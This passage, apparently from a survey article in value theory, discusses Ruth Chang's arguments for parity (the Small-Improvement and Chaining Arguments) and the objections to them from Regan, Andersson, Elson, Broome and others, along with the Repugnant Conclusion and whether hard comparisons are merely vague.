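If we can't trust judgments about particular pairs, we can turn to Chang's abstract version of the argument, which relies on a general claim instead. Someone who has never looked at a painting could still be told enough about paintings to find it plausible that some tiny improvements can't turn a painting that is less beautiful than another into one that is more beautiful. Careers seem to be similar. It is plausible that adding one dollar to the salary can't turn a legal career that is worse than a particular philosophical career into one that is better than it. We can call this the dollar principle.

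Legal careers can be arranged in a line so that each pays one dollar less than the one above it and is otherwise identical. The salary at the top is high enough to make the legal career better than the philosophical one, and the salary at the bottom is low enough to make it worse. If every legal career in the line were either better or worse than the philosophical career, then somewhere a worse one would pay just one dollar less than a better one. The dollar principle rules this out. So at least one legal career in the line is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.

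Suppose that a legal career with a salary of $80,000 is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career. If the two were equally good, the same legal career would be better than the philosophical career at $80,000.50 and worse at $79,999.50. But the dollar principle rules out a one-dollar difference in salary changing the legal career from worse to better. So the legal career at $80,000 is not better than, worse than or equal to the philosophical career.

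The fifty-cent step works for any salary, so if the dollar principle is true, no salary would make the legal career exactly as good as the philosophical one. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, reads Chang as arguing that very diverse items will normally never be equally good. This is a stronger conclusion than that of the original argument, which was about one pair at a time.

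Chang notes that some pairs may not fit this set-up, because the options may be so different that no amount of money could take one from worse than the other to better. Given her nominal-notable argument, she thinks such pairs are hard to find. The present argument needs only some pairs where money can take one option from worse to better.

The dollar principle avoids the original form of Regan's objection because it doesn't require anyone to know how any two actual careers compare. Regan can't just reply that he is uncertain. He has to say that the principle is false, and that for every legal career of this kind there is an exact salary, down to the cent or a fraction of a cent, at which it and the philosophical career are equally good. That is a strange thing to believe, and the main achievement of the abstract version is to commit the objector to it.

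Regan's view that a dollar can turn a worse career into a better one isn't absurd, though. The dollar principle, which denies this, is obviously false of two careers that are identical except for their salaries. If one pays $80,000, the other is worse at $79,999.50 and better at $80,000.50. Chang therefore has to restrict the principle to options that are very different from each other, and Regan will ask why the difference in kind should matter. The principle also sounds more compelling than it should, because "worse" and "better" suggest a big change. Regan's view is much easier to accept when described as the dollar turning a career that is worse by fifty cents' worth into one that is better by fifty cents' worth.

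This version looks more like the paradox of the heap than the other does, and Chang answers it in a separate argument about vagueness.

### Do the reasons for the premises conflict?

Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza made a different objection in 2010, directed at the version of the argument about preferences. Its conclusion is that rationality doesn't require a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Its premises are that a rational person may have the preferences in the lawyer and philosopher example, and that her preferences must satisfy PI-transitivity. Gustafsson summarizes the objection in his thesis, *Essays on value, preference and freedom*: there might be reasons to believe each premise, but these reasons conflict, so we have no reason to believe the premises together.

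We can have a reason to believe one thing and a reason to believe another without having a reason to believe both. Suppose one newspaper reports that the finance minister has resigned and the foreign minister is staying on, while another reports the reverse. Each report gives us some reason to believe that one of the ministers has resigned, but together they give us no reason to believe that both have.

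Something similar could happen with a familiar defence of PI-transitivity. Suppose that a woman is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A, but doesn't prefer A+ to B. She may trade A+ for B and then B for A, and so, like the tea drinker, end up with something she likes less than what she started with. This seems a good reason to think that rational preferences satisfy PI-transitivity. But Rabinowicz (2009) notes that a person who isn't indifferent, and just has no settled disposition to choose between B and either version of A, might make the same two trades. If the danger of bad trades is our reason for requiring PI-transitivity, it is equally a reason to call the preferences in the lawyer and philosopher example irrational, so the support for one premise would undermine the other.

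Carlson, in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), replies that the conflict can be avoided by modifying one of the premises. If so, the objection counts against one formulation of the argument but doesn't show that the argument is defective in principle. The modified premise would still need support of its own.

Chang may not need the repair, since her argument is about value. The teacher with the three essays seems confused because of what "equally good" means, not because someone could trick her into bad trades. If that is our reason for accepting PI-transitivity for value, it doesn't count against premises 1 to 3, and there is no conflict. But some philosophers define two things as equally good when we ought to be indifferent between them. They can't give this reply, because for them the principle about value is really a principle about preference, so they will need Carlson's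 reply or something like it.

### What the conclusion leaves open

If the argument is sound, "better", "worse" and "equally good" all fail to apply to some pairs of options. Raz keeps the Trichotomy Thesis and so concludes that these options are incomparable. The three premises don't support the thesis, but they don't refute it either, because it covers only comparable things and Raz thinks these options aren't comparable.

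The argument shows only that neither the lawyer's career nor the philosopher's is better than the other, and that they aren't equally good. In her 2012 article, Chang compares this to learning that a thing isn't red, which doesn't tell you what colour it is. The careers might be on a par, or they might be incomparable. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), adds that the argument doesn't distinguish incomparability from a kind of indeterminacy that comes from vague words. Raz and Chang can accept every premise and still disagree. To settle the matter, we would need some reason to think that at least one of these pairs is comparable.

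## Evidence from chains of small changes

Chang argues that at least some of these pairs are comparable, using what she calls the Chaining Argument. She assumes that the Small-Improvement Argument works for Mozart and Michelangelo. She then considers a series of sculptors. The first is exactly like Michelangelo except that he is slightly worse in one respect, such as technical skill. Each later sculptor is slightly worse in one respect than the one before, down to Talentlessi, the very bad artist from the nominal-notable argument. Talentlessi is plainly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable.

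Chang then works back up the line. The sculptor just above Talentlessi is slightly better in one respect. Chang thinks so small a difference can't make this sculptor incomparable with Mozart if Talentlessi is comparable with him. The same reasoning applies to each sculptor up to Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Since none of the three standard relations holds between them, some fourth relation must.

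Chang's premise, the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle (or difference principle), holds that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. Her argument requires only that neighbours in the line of sculptors be alike except for one small difference in one respect. Each sculptor need not be less creative overall than the one above him. Respects can interact, as when a life with slightly less pleasure is better because it is more balanced.

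Chang's argument assumes that if Mozart is comparable with one sculptor, he is also comparable with another who is almost identical to the first. Talentlessi and Michelangelo are very far from identical, so she needs the whole line of sculptors between them. Her assumption is weaker than the claim that comparability is transitive. If comparability were transitive, she could skip the line of sculptors, because Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi is comparable with Michelangelo. But no incomparabilist would accept transitivity, because any two geniuses are comparable with some hopeless artist, and it would follow that all geniuses are comparable with each other.

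Chang defends the difference principle partly because she finds it hard to accept that a slight change in one of two careers, such as hang gliding and corporate law, could turn them from comparable to incomparable. But small changes often do alter how two things compare. If two legal careers are equally good, an extra dollar makes one of them better. So the principle can't rest on a general idea that small changes never matter to comparisons. Chang also argues from her view that two things are comparable when there is an evaluative difference between them. If there is some difference in value between the two careers, she asks, how could a tiny change leave no difference at all, not even a difference of zero? This question will have force for people who already think of value in this way. Raz could answer that comparisons between very different things fail when neither is far enough ahead,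 and that they have to fail at some point.

### Respects that we can't balance

Chang concedes that the principle sometimes fails. Suppose that we can't compare one person's well-being with another's, as many economists have believed since the 1930s. We can still compare some outcomes using a Pareto rule, on which one outcome is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Two outcomes are equally good if each person is equally well off in both, and all other pairs are incomparable. Write (10, 9) for an outcome in which your well-being is 10 and mine is 9. Then (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, because you do better in one and I do better in the other. If your well-being in the second outcome rises from 9 to 10, it becomes (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A small change in one respect has made two incomparable outcomes comparable, and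 reversing it makes them incomparable again.

Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where we can balance the relevant respects against each other, as we balance a high salary against a pleasant workplace. Options may still be incomparable where no balancing is possible. She admits that balancing is especially difficult in hard cases, but she sees no general rule like Pareto's that would make the options in them incomparable. We have to decide case by case whether the argument applies.

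The restriction may not be enough, because we might be able to balance two respects only roughly. Suppose one unit of musical creativity is worth at least half a unit of sculptural creativity and at most two units, and nothing narrows this range. A composer with 10 musical units is then more creative than a sculptor with 4 sculptural units, whichever rate in the range we use, and less creative than a sculptor with 21. If the sculptor has 6, the answer depends on the rate. The border is at 5, and a tiny improvement can take a sculptor across it. Chang would say that the sculptor has gone from being worse than the composer to being on a par with him. Raz would say that the two have become incomparable. We balanced the two kinds of creativity throughout, so being able to balance them doesn't tell us which description is right.

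Chang considers another problem. Paraphrasing Hegel, she says that enough change of one kind can bring about change of another kind. If the pay for a legal career rises in small steps from an ordinary salary to $515,600, which she gives as the average income of the richest 1 percent of American households, at some point the lawyer gains a new value, membership of the upper class. The well-paid career may then be clearly comparable with a career in hang gliding, but we can't infer step by step that the lower-paid careers at the start of the chain are too, because they lack that value.

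Chang answers that the worry about new values doesn't arise for every pair, and that Michelangelo's line seems to be free of it. Where it does arise, we can sometimes give the earlier items a poor version of the new value, so that every item has the same values. Or we can use two lines, improving the legal career and worsening the hang gliding career in small steps until the two are clearly comparable, and stopping before any new value appears. This is a good answer, since she needs only one pair for which the argument works.

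### Does the principle prove too much?

In *Parity and Comparability*, Andersson (2016) objects that the difference principle begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. He gives the objection in full in his doctoral thesis, *How It All Relates* (2017). Any difference between two things, he says, consists of a finite number of small differences, each in a single respect. Mozart is trivially comparable with an exact copy of himself. We can alter the copy one small step at a time until he has become Michelangelo. By the difference principle, no step can make the copy incomparable with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, without any appeal to Talentlessi. The same method works for any other pair, so the principle implies that almost nothing is incomparable apart from cases like the Pareto example.

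It isn't clear that this shows that Chang begs the question. The premises of any valid argument entail its conclusion, and a principle can be plausible before we notice what follows from it. But if the principle rules out nearly all incomparability at once, then Raz has no reason to grant it, and the story about Talentlessi doesn't give him one.

Chang could reply that the copy of Mozart has to acquire some skill in sculpture, and that a step that introduces a new respect of comparison isn't a small change in her sense. But her own answer to the Hegelian worry makes this reply difficult. If we may add a poor version of a new value to the earlier items in a line, we can start with a Mozart who made dreadful sculptures. She could also point out that her principle covers only very different things, whereas Mozart and his copy are alike. Andersson seems right to reply that very different things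 are where we'd expect to find incomparability, so a principle that holds for them should hold for similar things too.

He also argues that the exceptions weaken the principle's intuitive appeal. The idea that small changes can't make things incomparable seems just as natural in the Pareto example until we look at the numbers, so we can't trust that intuition to tell us where the principle holds. He further objects that even if we construct Talentlessi by making Michelangelo worse in small steps, the result might not be worse than Mozart. This is less convincing, because we can continue until the sculptor has hardly any creativity left in any respect, and few people would deny that he is then less creative than Mozart.

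Andersson himself thinks that one of the three standard relations always holds, although we may not know which, and vague language sometimes makes it indeterminate. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) also appeals to vagueness, objecting that the Chaining Argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable".

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit made another chain of small changes famous in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain different numbers of people. The chain begins with A, a large population whose members all have excellent lives. B has many more people, but their lives are all slightly less good. B seems better, because the extra good lives make up for the slight loss of quality. C differs from B in the same way that B differs from A, and the sequence continues to Z, a vast population whose members have lives barely worth living. If each population is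 better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, Z is better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought that the correct moral theory must avoid it.

Some philosophers, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, respond by denying that "better than" is transitive. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021), Chang keeps transitivity but denies that every population in the sequence is better than the one before. She proposes that in some zone of the sequence, each population is only on a par with its predecessor. If Q comes right after P in this zone, then even if P is better than A, it doesn't follow that Q is better than A.

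Toby Handfield has shown that if A is better than Z, parity must hold at more than one step in the sequence. Suppose instead that each item is better than the one before it, except that Q is on a par with its predecessor, P. Then P is better than A, A is better than Z, and Z is better than Q. By transitivity P is better than Q, which contradicts the assumption that they are on a par.

A series of steps, none of them for the worse, could lead from an excellent world to a poor one because parity isn't transitive. The philosophical career can be on a par with both legal careers even though one of them is better than the other. We can therefore move from the worse legal career to the better one through the philosophical career, or in the opposite direction, without either step being for the worse.

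Raz could agree that the chain breaks between P and Q and say that they are incomparable. Chang uses the difference principle against this. Suppose that the people in P have comfortable middle-class lives, and that Q has 50% more people, whose lives are very slightly less good. Let P+ have as many people as Q, with lives as good as those in P. P+ is better than P, so the two are comparable. Q differs from P+ only by a small drop in quality, so by the principle Q is comparable with P as well. Anyone Andersson has persuaded to doubt the principle will doubt this argument too, so the population case doesn't give the Chaining Argument independent support.

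Chang's other argument is that only parity respects the idea that makes the sequence tempting: a large gain in numbers can compensate for a small loss of quality. The pair (100, 1000) stands for a world of 1,000 people with lives of quality 100, where the 100 is only a label. The world (99, 1000) is worse. Suppose we compensate by adding 500 people, which gives (99, 1500). If better, worse and equal cover every comparison, the addition can compensate only by making the new world better than the original or equally good, and if it is equally good, adding one more person makes it better. We can then repeat the process all the way to Z. Chang says the addition can also compensate by changing the new world from worse to on a par. If you leave the vanilla out of a chocolate cake and add orange essence, you may have made up for the loss even if the cake isn't better than before or exactly as good.

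It does sound natural to say that the orange makes up for the vanilla. But people who find each step of the sequence compelling think the larger population is *better*, and Chang has to deny this at some steps. She acknowledges the rival idea that enough extra lives can always make a world better, but argues that it is probably false, since twice as many crummy lives may not be better than the original number of slightly less crummy ones. So she keeps the idea of compensation, but only in a weak sense. For utilitarians who accept the Repugnant Conclusion, the sequence leaves nothing for parity to explain.

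### Parfit's imprecision

Parfit also wanted to keep transitivity, and his solution relies on rough comparability, which he later called imprecision. In a passage Chang quotes, Parfit says that five minutes of ecstasy couldn't be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

Parfit's solution starts from the idea that some losses of quality are so important that no number of extra lives could make up for them. Chang illustrates this by imagining that a world where enough people have Beethoven and Picasso is better than one where any number of people have only the rock band Supertramp and some excellent limericks. The usual objection is that this would require a sharp threshold, with lives just below it almost as good as lives just above it. Parfit replaces the threshold with a zone. A population P is better than every population beyond the zone, however large, but within the zone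 each population is "imprecisely equally good" as the one before.

Parfit says that two things are imprecisely equally good when neither is better, but some third thing could be better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. This is the pattern in the Small-Improvement Argument. Chang points out that although imprecise betterness is a kind of betterness, imprecise equality can't be a kind of equality, because equality is transitive and imprecise equality isn't. She concludes that Parfit had described a fourth relation without recognising it.

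This creates a dilemma for Parfit. If imprecise equality were a kind of equality, we could add people to a population in the zone until it was better than the one before, and the chain to Z would be unbroken again. If it isn't, it is hard to distinguish from parity. Parfit's best option is probably to accept that it isn't a kind of equality, and then the disagreement is mostly about whether the relation is basic. But he would also need to show that the populations are comparable. Chang notes that without this requirement, his description would fit incomparable things too.

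Chang also objects that Parfit's solution doesn't cover every chain. She imagines a world of 1,000 people with upper-class lives. At each of fifty steps, everyone becomes slightly worse off and one person is added, until there are 1,050 people with lower-class lives. She thinks each world could seem better than the one before, although the last is clearly worse than the first. Parfit's threshold can't explain this, because a large enough number of lower-class lives might well be better than a thousand upper-class ones.

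The example isn't very persuasive, because the steps don't look like improvements. Suppose quality falls from 100 to 50, by one at each step. The first step takes one unit from each of 1,000 people and adds one person with a life worth 99, so the total drops from 100,000 to 99,099. Chang invites doubters to adjust the numbers, but if total well-being rose at every step, it would be higher at the end than at the beginning. Someone who judges worlds by other standards may still find the steps attractive, but most people could reject this chain at the first step without Parfit's threshold or parity.

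### Why would parity begin at a small step?

Chang's difference principle says that a small change can't turn "comparable" into "incomparable". It allows a small change to turn "better" into "on a par", as Chang accepts for a step in Parfit's sequence, because things that are on a par are comparable. The line of sculptors contains a similar change, since the sculptors near the bottom are worse than Mozart, while Michelangelo is on a par with him.

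One of Chang's reasons for rejecting incomparability also counts against parity. She finds it strange that, in a series of steps of the same kind, each population could be better than the last, then incomparable with it for a while, and then perhaps better again. Her own proposal has the same pattern, with "on a par" in place of "incomparable", and is just as strange.

She explains the pattern by proposing that values have what she calls neighbourhoods. Soho and the Upper West Side are different kinds of place to live, and she thinks neither is better. In the same way, "extremely large numbers of lower-class lives" and "vast numbers of lives at subsistence" could be two ways for a population to have value, neither better than the other. If two neighbourhoods are on a par, she says, everything in one is on a par with everything in the other. So the first population past the border between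 them is on a par with the one before it, even though the drop in quality is no bigger than at earlier steps. This fits the common reaction that somewhere between A and Z there must be a change in kind, which is hard to notice because the steps are small.

Neighbourhoods explain why the chain might break at one step and not another, but they don't explain why the break should be parity, since Raz could say that the two neighbourhoods are incomparable. The claim that everything in one neighbourhood is on a par with everything in the other also seems too strong. If there is no upper limit on "extremely large", a googol of lower-class lives (1 followed by a hundred zeros) would be only on a par with a billion lives at subsistence, even though the first population is bigger and everyone in it is better off. Chang could set an upper limit, but then she would have to say how populations above it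 compare with the others.

### Can parity survive any number of extra people?

Handfield and Rabinowicz raise a harder problem for the proposal, and Chang sets out the problem and tries to answer it. Suppose Q is on a par with P, but would be better than P if it had a million more people. Then we could put the larger version of Q into the sequence, and the chain of improvements would continue. The chain stops for good only if Q remains on a par with P no matter how many people we add.

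Parity doesn't usually behave like this. If two careers are on a par, a big enough rise in salary will normally make one of them better. Chang agrees, but thinks that in some neighbourhoods quality matters so much that extra quantity doesn't affect the comparison. For example, sixty-five years of excruciating torture leaves a person unable to live anything like a normal life, and so does seventy years of slightly milder torture. She thinks that the longer ordeal isn't worse, because both ruin the whole life, and that the two are on a par. She also thinks a world with a billion people at subsistence is on a par with one that has a hundred thousand more, or any larger number.

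This is hard to accept because Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in very different ways, while the bigger world differs from the smaller one only in having more people whose lives are worth living. Chang says that these lives add value but that the neighbourhood "swamps" this value. Anyone who thinks that an extra good life makes a world better will want to know why extra lives stop doing so after the first billion.

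Rabinowicz gives a different explanation of how P and Q could stay on a par as we add people to Q. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh quality of life against the number of people, and some reasonable views would favour P however many we added. If other reasonable views favour Q, the two are on a par. Chang objects that views this extreme would also have to count as reasonable in other comparisons. Many pairs in which one option is clearly better would then turn out to be on a par, because some reasonable view would favour the worse one.

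Chang admits in a note that philosophers who keep the Trichotomy Thesis could also appeal to swamping, though she thinks they would find it hard to defend. An appeal to swamping would let them stop the sequence at the same step by saying that P and Q are incomparable, however many people Q contains.

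## Whether hard cases are only borderline cases

A million grains of sand make a heap. Taking one grain away from a heap always seems to leave a heap, so 999,999 grains make a heap too. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites. Its premises look true and its reasoning looks valid, but its conclusion is plainly false. The usual diagnosis is that "heap" is vague. We can't point to a grain that makes the difference, so we accept the false claim that no grain ever does.

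Chang's arguments for parity also rely on small steps. If their appeal comes from vague words, then parity is, as Chang states the objection, "nothing more than a name for borderline cases" of better, worse and equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo would then be a borderline case, like Herbert, her example of a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

Supervaluation, a popular theory of vagueness, makes the charge more precise. A vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it exact. "Bald" could mean having fewer than 10,000 hairs, or fewer than 10,001. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. We might sharpen "more creative" by fixing how much each kind of creativity counts. Mozart would be more creative on some weightings and Michelangelo on others. On every weighting, one of them is more creative or they are equally creative, so it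 is definitely true that one of the three standard relations holds. But none of the three definitely holds, because none holds on every weighting.

The vagueness view is a better reply to the dollar principle (the claim that a dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one) than Regan's appeal to ignorance. Regan had to accept that there is an exact but unknown salary at which the two careers are equal. On the vagueness view, each sharpening of "better" has its own crossover salary, so no salary is definitely the crossover and nobody is missing a fact. The dollar principle sounds true because we can't name the dollar that matters, just as we can't name the grain that makes a heap. Chang points out that the principle isn't a sorites premise, because repeating it doesn't lead to the conclusion that no amount of money could make the legal career better. But she grants that someone who thinks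 "better" is vague can redescribe the careers in the middle of the line as borderline cases.

### Elson's dilemma for the Chaining Argument

The Chaining Argument, which runs in small steps from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, has the form of a sorites, but arguments of that form can be sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach by adding ones is a natural number. This argument is sound because "natural number" isn't vague. Chang suggests that "comparable" may not be vague either. Vague adjectives such as "bald" and "round" come in degrees, while two things seem to be either comparable or not. She doesn't claim that this settles the matter.

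Elson argues that if Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, as Raz thinks, then at some point as sculptors improve from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, they stop being comparable with Mozart. The border between the comparable and incomparable sculptors must be either vague or sharp.

Suppose comparability with Mozart is vague, so that some sculptors are definitely comparable with him, some are definitely incomparable, and others are in between. Chang's difference principle, that a small change in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, then looks like the claim that one more pound can't make someone rich. That claim is also hard to deny, but if we start with a person who has £1 and apply it 999,999 times, we conclude that a millionaire isn't rich.

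If the border is sharp, so that one tiny improvement takes a sculptor from comparable to incomparable, the argument is no longer a sorites. But the difference principle is just the denial that such a border exists. Anyone who believes in the border will therefore reject the principle, and accepting the principle already rules out the border without the Talentlessi example. Elson concludes that the argument begs the question against a sharp border, or at best adds nothing to whatever case Chang can make for the principle itself.

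The half of the dilemma that assumes a sharp border between comparability and incomparability isn't very damaging to Raz on its own. It is hard to believe that slightly better technique could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, and Chang could fairly ask Raz to explain how. Raz can easily reply, though, that the border is vague. The intuition behind the difference principle might give him reason to accept a vague border instead of a sharp one, but it gives him no reason to accept parity.

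Chang had anticipated this reply, arguing that if Mozart and Michelangelo aren't a borderline case of "better", "worse" or "equally good", they aren't a borderline case of "comparable" either. But Elson's borderline cases are sculptors further down the line, between those who are worse than Mozart and those who are incomparable with him. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, her chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Chang answers that Elson needs "comparable" to be vague while "better", "worse" and "equally good" are all precise, which she finds implausible. He doesn't seem to need that, because if it is unclear whether a sculptor is worse than Mozart or incomparable with him, then "worse" and "comparable" are both vague.

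Elson acknowledges that he hasn't proved that the Chaining Argument is a sorites, or that there is no parity. We know that the argument about the pounds goes wrong somewhere because a millionaire is obviously rich, but it isn't obvious in the same way that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. He has given incomparabilists a way to explain why the Chaining Argument is attractive without accepting its conclusion.

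### How the cases strike us

Chang has two reasons, independent of the Chaining Argument, for thinking that Mozart and Michelangelo aren't a borderline case of "more creative". The first is that we react differently to borderline cases. If Herbert is borderline bald and we feel some inclination to call him bald, we also feel some inclination to call him not bald, although one may be stronger. But when the committee compared the philosophers Aye and Bea, its research inclined it to judge that Aye is not more talented than Bea, without also inclining it to judge that Aye is more talented.

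Ryan Wasserman suggested that the reactions might differ because "bald" describes one man while "more talented than" relates two people. Chang sees no such difference. A fairer check would use a vague comparison unrelated to value, and John Broome's chapter in the same volume contains one. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. For some colours in the middle of the range, it is hard to say whether they or the orange are redder. Many people would probably say that neither is redder, and would not be inclined to say that the orange is. Broome thinks this is an ordinary case of vagueness.

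If he is right, people can have the reaction Chang describes in cases that involve only vagueness. Chang remarks in a note that two very different reds might be on a par in redness, though she admits this is controversial. This wouldn't help her here, because we would need to know whether the colours are on a par or borderline before we could use the reaction as evidence. She grants that the force of this argument may not be entirely clear, and relies more on her other reason.

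### Whether a coin could settle it

Suppose Jack has to sort things into two piles, those a word applies to and those it doesn't. He knows all the relevant facts, and nothing depends on the result. When he comes to Herbert, he knows exactly how many hairs Herbert has and how they are distributed, and sees that Herbert is a borderline case of "bald". Jack may toss a coin and put Herbert in the "bald" pile. If Jill tosses a coin and puts him in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree. Neither has found out whether Herbert is bald, but they have nothing left to discuss about where to put him.

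Next Jack has to decide whether keeping a certain promise was morally better than another act that brought great happiness. Flipping a coin to decide seems inappropriate here. If Jack puts the pair in the "morally better" pile and Jill doesn't, they really disagree, and each can give arguments. Jack also can't make up an exact new word, "schmorally better", and sort the acts by that, because he was asked which act is *morally* better. Chang thinks the same is true of trivial questions, such as which of two china patterns is prettier.

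Chang uses "resolutional remainder" for the question that stays open after someone has decided a case arbitrarily. Sorting Herbert leaves no remainder, but sorting the two acts does. A survey could show whether most people would object to tossing a coin, but her claim is about whether the toss answers the question. Some defenders of vagueness attribute the remainder to the anxiety and regret that come with important decisions. Chang replies with the example of a primary school teacher who finds it hard to say which of two finger paintings, Timmy's or Tommy's, is more beautiful. Very little depends on the answer, but the teacher can't settle the question by declaring Timmy's the winner.

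Another objection is that choosing a weighting is like choosing a sharpening. If we can make "bald" exact by picking a number of hairs, the objection goes, we can make "more philosophically talented" exact by picking how much originality counts against clarity. Chang answers that philosophers can sensibly argue over whether originality matters more than clarity, while nobody argues over whether baldness starts at 10,000 hairs or 10,001. This is a good answer, and it makes it hard to believe that hard cases are exactly like Herbert's.

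It is less clear what the remainder is evidence of. A coin toss also can't settle which of two almost identical stones is heavier, because there is a fact about their weights. Stephen Schiffer has suggested that whether abortion is wrong is indeterminate in much the same way as borderline cases are, and Chang objects that nobody could resolve that question by arbitrary choice either. But that question doesn't ask how two goods compare, so it isn't a candidate for parity. A remainder seems to occur wherever a question calls for reasons or evidence. It also doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability. Chang explains the remainder in her 2022 chapter by saying that if two careers are on a par, declaring one better leaves the matter open because it isn't true that one is better. Raz could explain it in the same way by saying that the careers are incomparable.

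Chang can accept all of this, because her argument works by elimination and she only needs the coin toss to rule out vagueness. Whether it does so depends on whether a vague word that expresses a value can leave a remainder. "Cruel" is surely vague, and Jack might have to sort a teasing remark that is borderline cruel. He and Jill would plausibly still have something to argue about after the toss. Chang discusses a general version of this objection, based on W. B. Gallie's idea that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that people can always argue about how to apply them. She replies that every existing account of vagueness allows people to settle borderline cases arbitrarily, so anyone who thinks that some borderline cases can't be settled this way needs a new account.

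One of Chang's examples shows that vagueness about value need not leave a remainder. If we add Chanel No. 5 to a pile of excrement drop by drop, it will eventually stop smelling disgusting, and we may draw the line at whichever drop we like. But only the amount of perfume changes, so there are no competing considerations to weigh. A word that depends on several considerations, whose importance is itself a matter of value, could be vague and still leave a remainder. The coin-flip test would then distinguish questions about how to weigh values from questions about where to draw a line, which is a real distinction but not the one between parity and vagueness.

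One of Chang's own suggestions adds to the doubt. She says in a note that a bicycle and a wall stud, a long piece of timber, may be on a par in bulkiness. If Jack had to decide whether the bicycle was bulkier than the stud, and nothing was at stake, flipping a coin would seem acceptable. Either the bicycle and the stud aren't on a par, or things can be on a par without leaving a remainder.

### Broome's collapsing principle

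Broome argues in the opposite direction. Everyone agrees that "better" is vague, and he thinks this leaves no room for parity or incomparability. He first made the argument in Chang's 1997 collection and restated it in his 2022 chapter. He calls two options "incommensurate" when neither is definitely better and they are not definitely equal. The incommensurateness is soft if it arises only because "better" is vague, and hard if it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equal. Parity and Raz's incomparability would both be hard.

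Take a philosophical career P and the line of legal careers that differ only in salary. Suppose the line has a hard zone in the middle, where the legal careers are definitely neither better nor worse than P and definitely not equal to it. Since "better" is vague, the edges of the zone should be vague too. So there should be a legal career L, just above the zone, such that it is unclear whether L is better than P, but clear that P is not better than L.

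Broome finds this puzzling. L has a higher standing in the comparison than P does, so why isn't it simply better? He turned the thought into what he calls the collapsing principle. Let x > y mean that x is better than y, and let D mean "definitely":

If D(not x > y), and not D(not y > x), then D(y > x).

If x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. Let x be P and y be L. P is definitely not better than L, and it is not definite that L is not better than P, so L is definitely better than P. This contradicts our choice of L as an option that was not clearly better than P. The hard zone can exist only if its edges are perfectly sharp, and hardly anyone thinks that comparisons between careers are that exact. Broome concludes that the whole zone is vague.

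Broome's argument doesn't depend on judgments about particular careers. Chang objects that we can't always arrange options in a line of steadily better ones, because a small change can bring in a new value or upset the balance of the whole. This is true, but it doesn't help her much, because her abstract version of the Small-Improvement Argument uses the same kind of line. Broome's argument therefore applies to the cases in which hers works.

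The weak point is the principle itself, to which Elson found a counterexample in his own holiday plans. He prefers large countries to countries that aren't large, and size makes no other difference to him. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but it isn't definite that France is no better than Ireland. According to the principle, France must then be definitely better than Ireland, which is possible only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

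Broome accepts this as a sound counterexample, but he thinks it works only because Elson's standard is so contrived, and that the principle may well be true in common cases. The example also contains no hard zone, since any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is equally good.

*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a counterexample to Broome's principle that uses an ordinary comparative, "heavier". Someone is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and halfway through it is indefinite whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but it isn't definite that the statue is no heavier than the original bronze. So by the principle the statue is definitely heavier. By the same reasoning, it is definitely lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. It would follow that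 only some of the crown is part of the statue, which is absurd. Broome could reply that the vagueness is in where the statue ends, not in "heavier". But he stated the principle for comparatives in general, and someone comparing two careers may also be unsure exactly what belongs to each.

Erik Carlson and others have pointed out that Elson's example does not refute a weaker principle, whose conclusion is only that y is definitely better than x *or equally good*. This principle would still rule out a hard zone. But Broome himself sees no independent reason to believe it once the original principle is rejected, and without one, Chang and Raz have little reason to change their minds.

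Broome also argues that vagueness fits how comparisons change by degrees. As the salary rises through a vague zone, the legal career gets closer to being definitely better than P. In a hard zone, a raise makes the legal career better than it was, but its standing against P seems to stay the same. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. It is unlikely to trouble Chang, who proposed parity because careers can improve slightly without changing how they compare with P.

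### The grammar of comparatives

Dorr and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Broome's without relying on the collapsing principle. They hold that natural language leaves no room for parity or incomparability, and their evidence is how people use words such as "better", "healthier" and "as good as".

They start from inferences that nearly everyone would accept, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" and "Taylor's paper is no less interesting than Kyle's, so it is at least as interesting." If two papers could be on a par, such inferences could lead from a truth to a falsehood, because Taylor's paper might not be as good as Kyle's even though Kyle's wasn't better. On their view, these inferences sound valid because they are valid, provided the adjective applies to both things.

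A defender of parity might answer that people who use "as good as" assume that one of the things is at least as good as the other. Someone who says that Ryan's Ferrari is in the garage assumes that he has one, and so does someone who denies that it is there or who begins a remark with "Even if Ryan's Ferrari is in the garage." But suppose that Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's and contains more mistakes. A teacher can still say, "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A minus." The teacher doesn't seem to assume anything about how the two papers compare overall.

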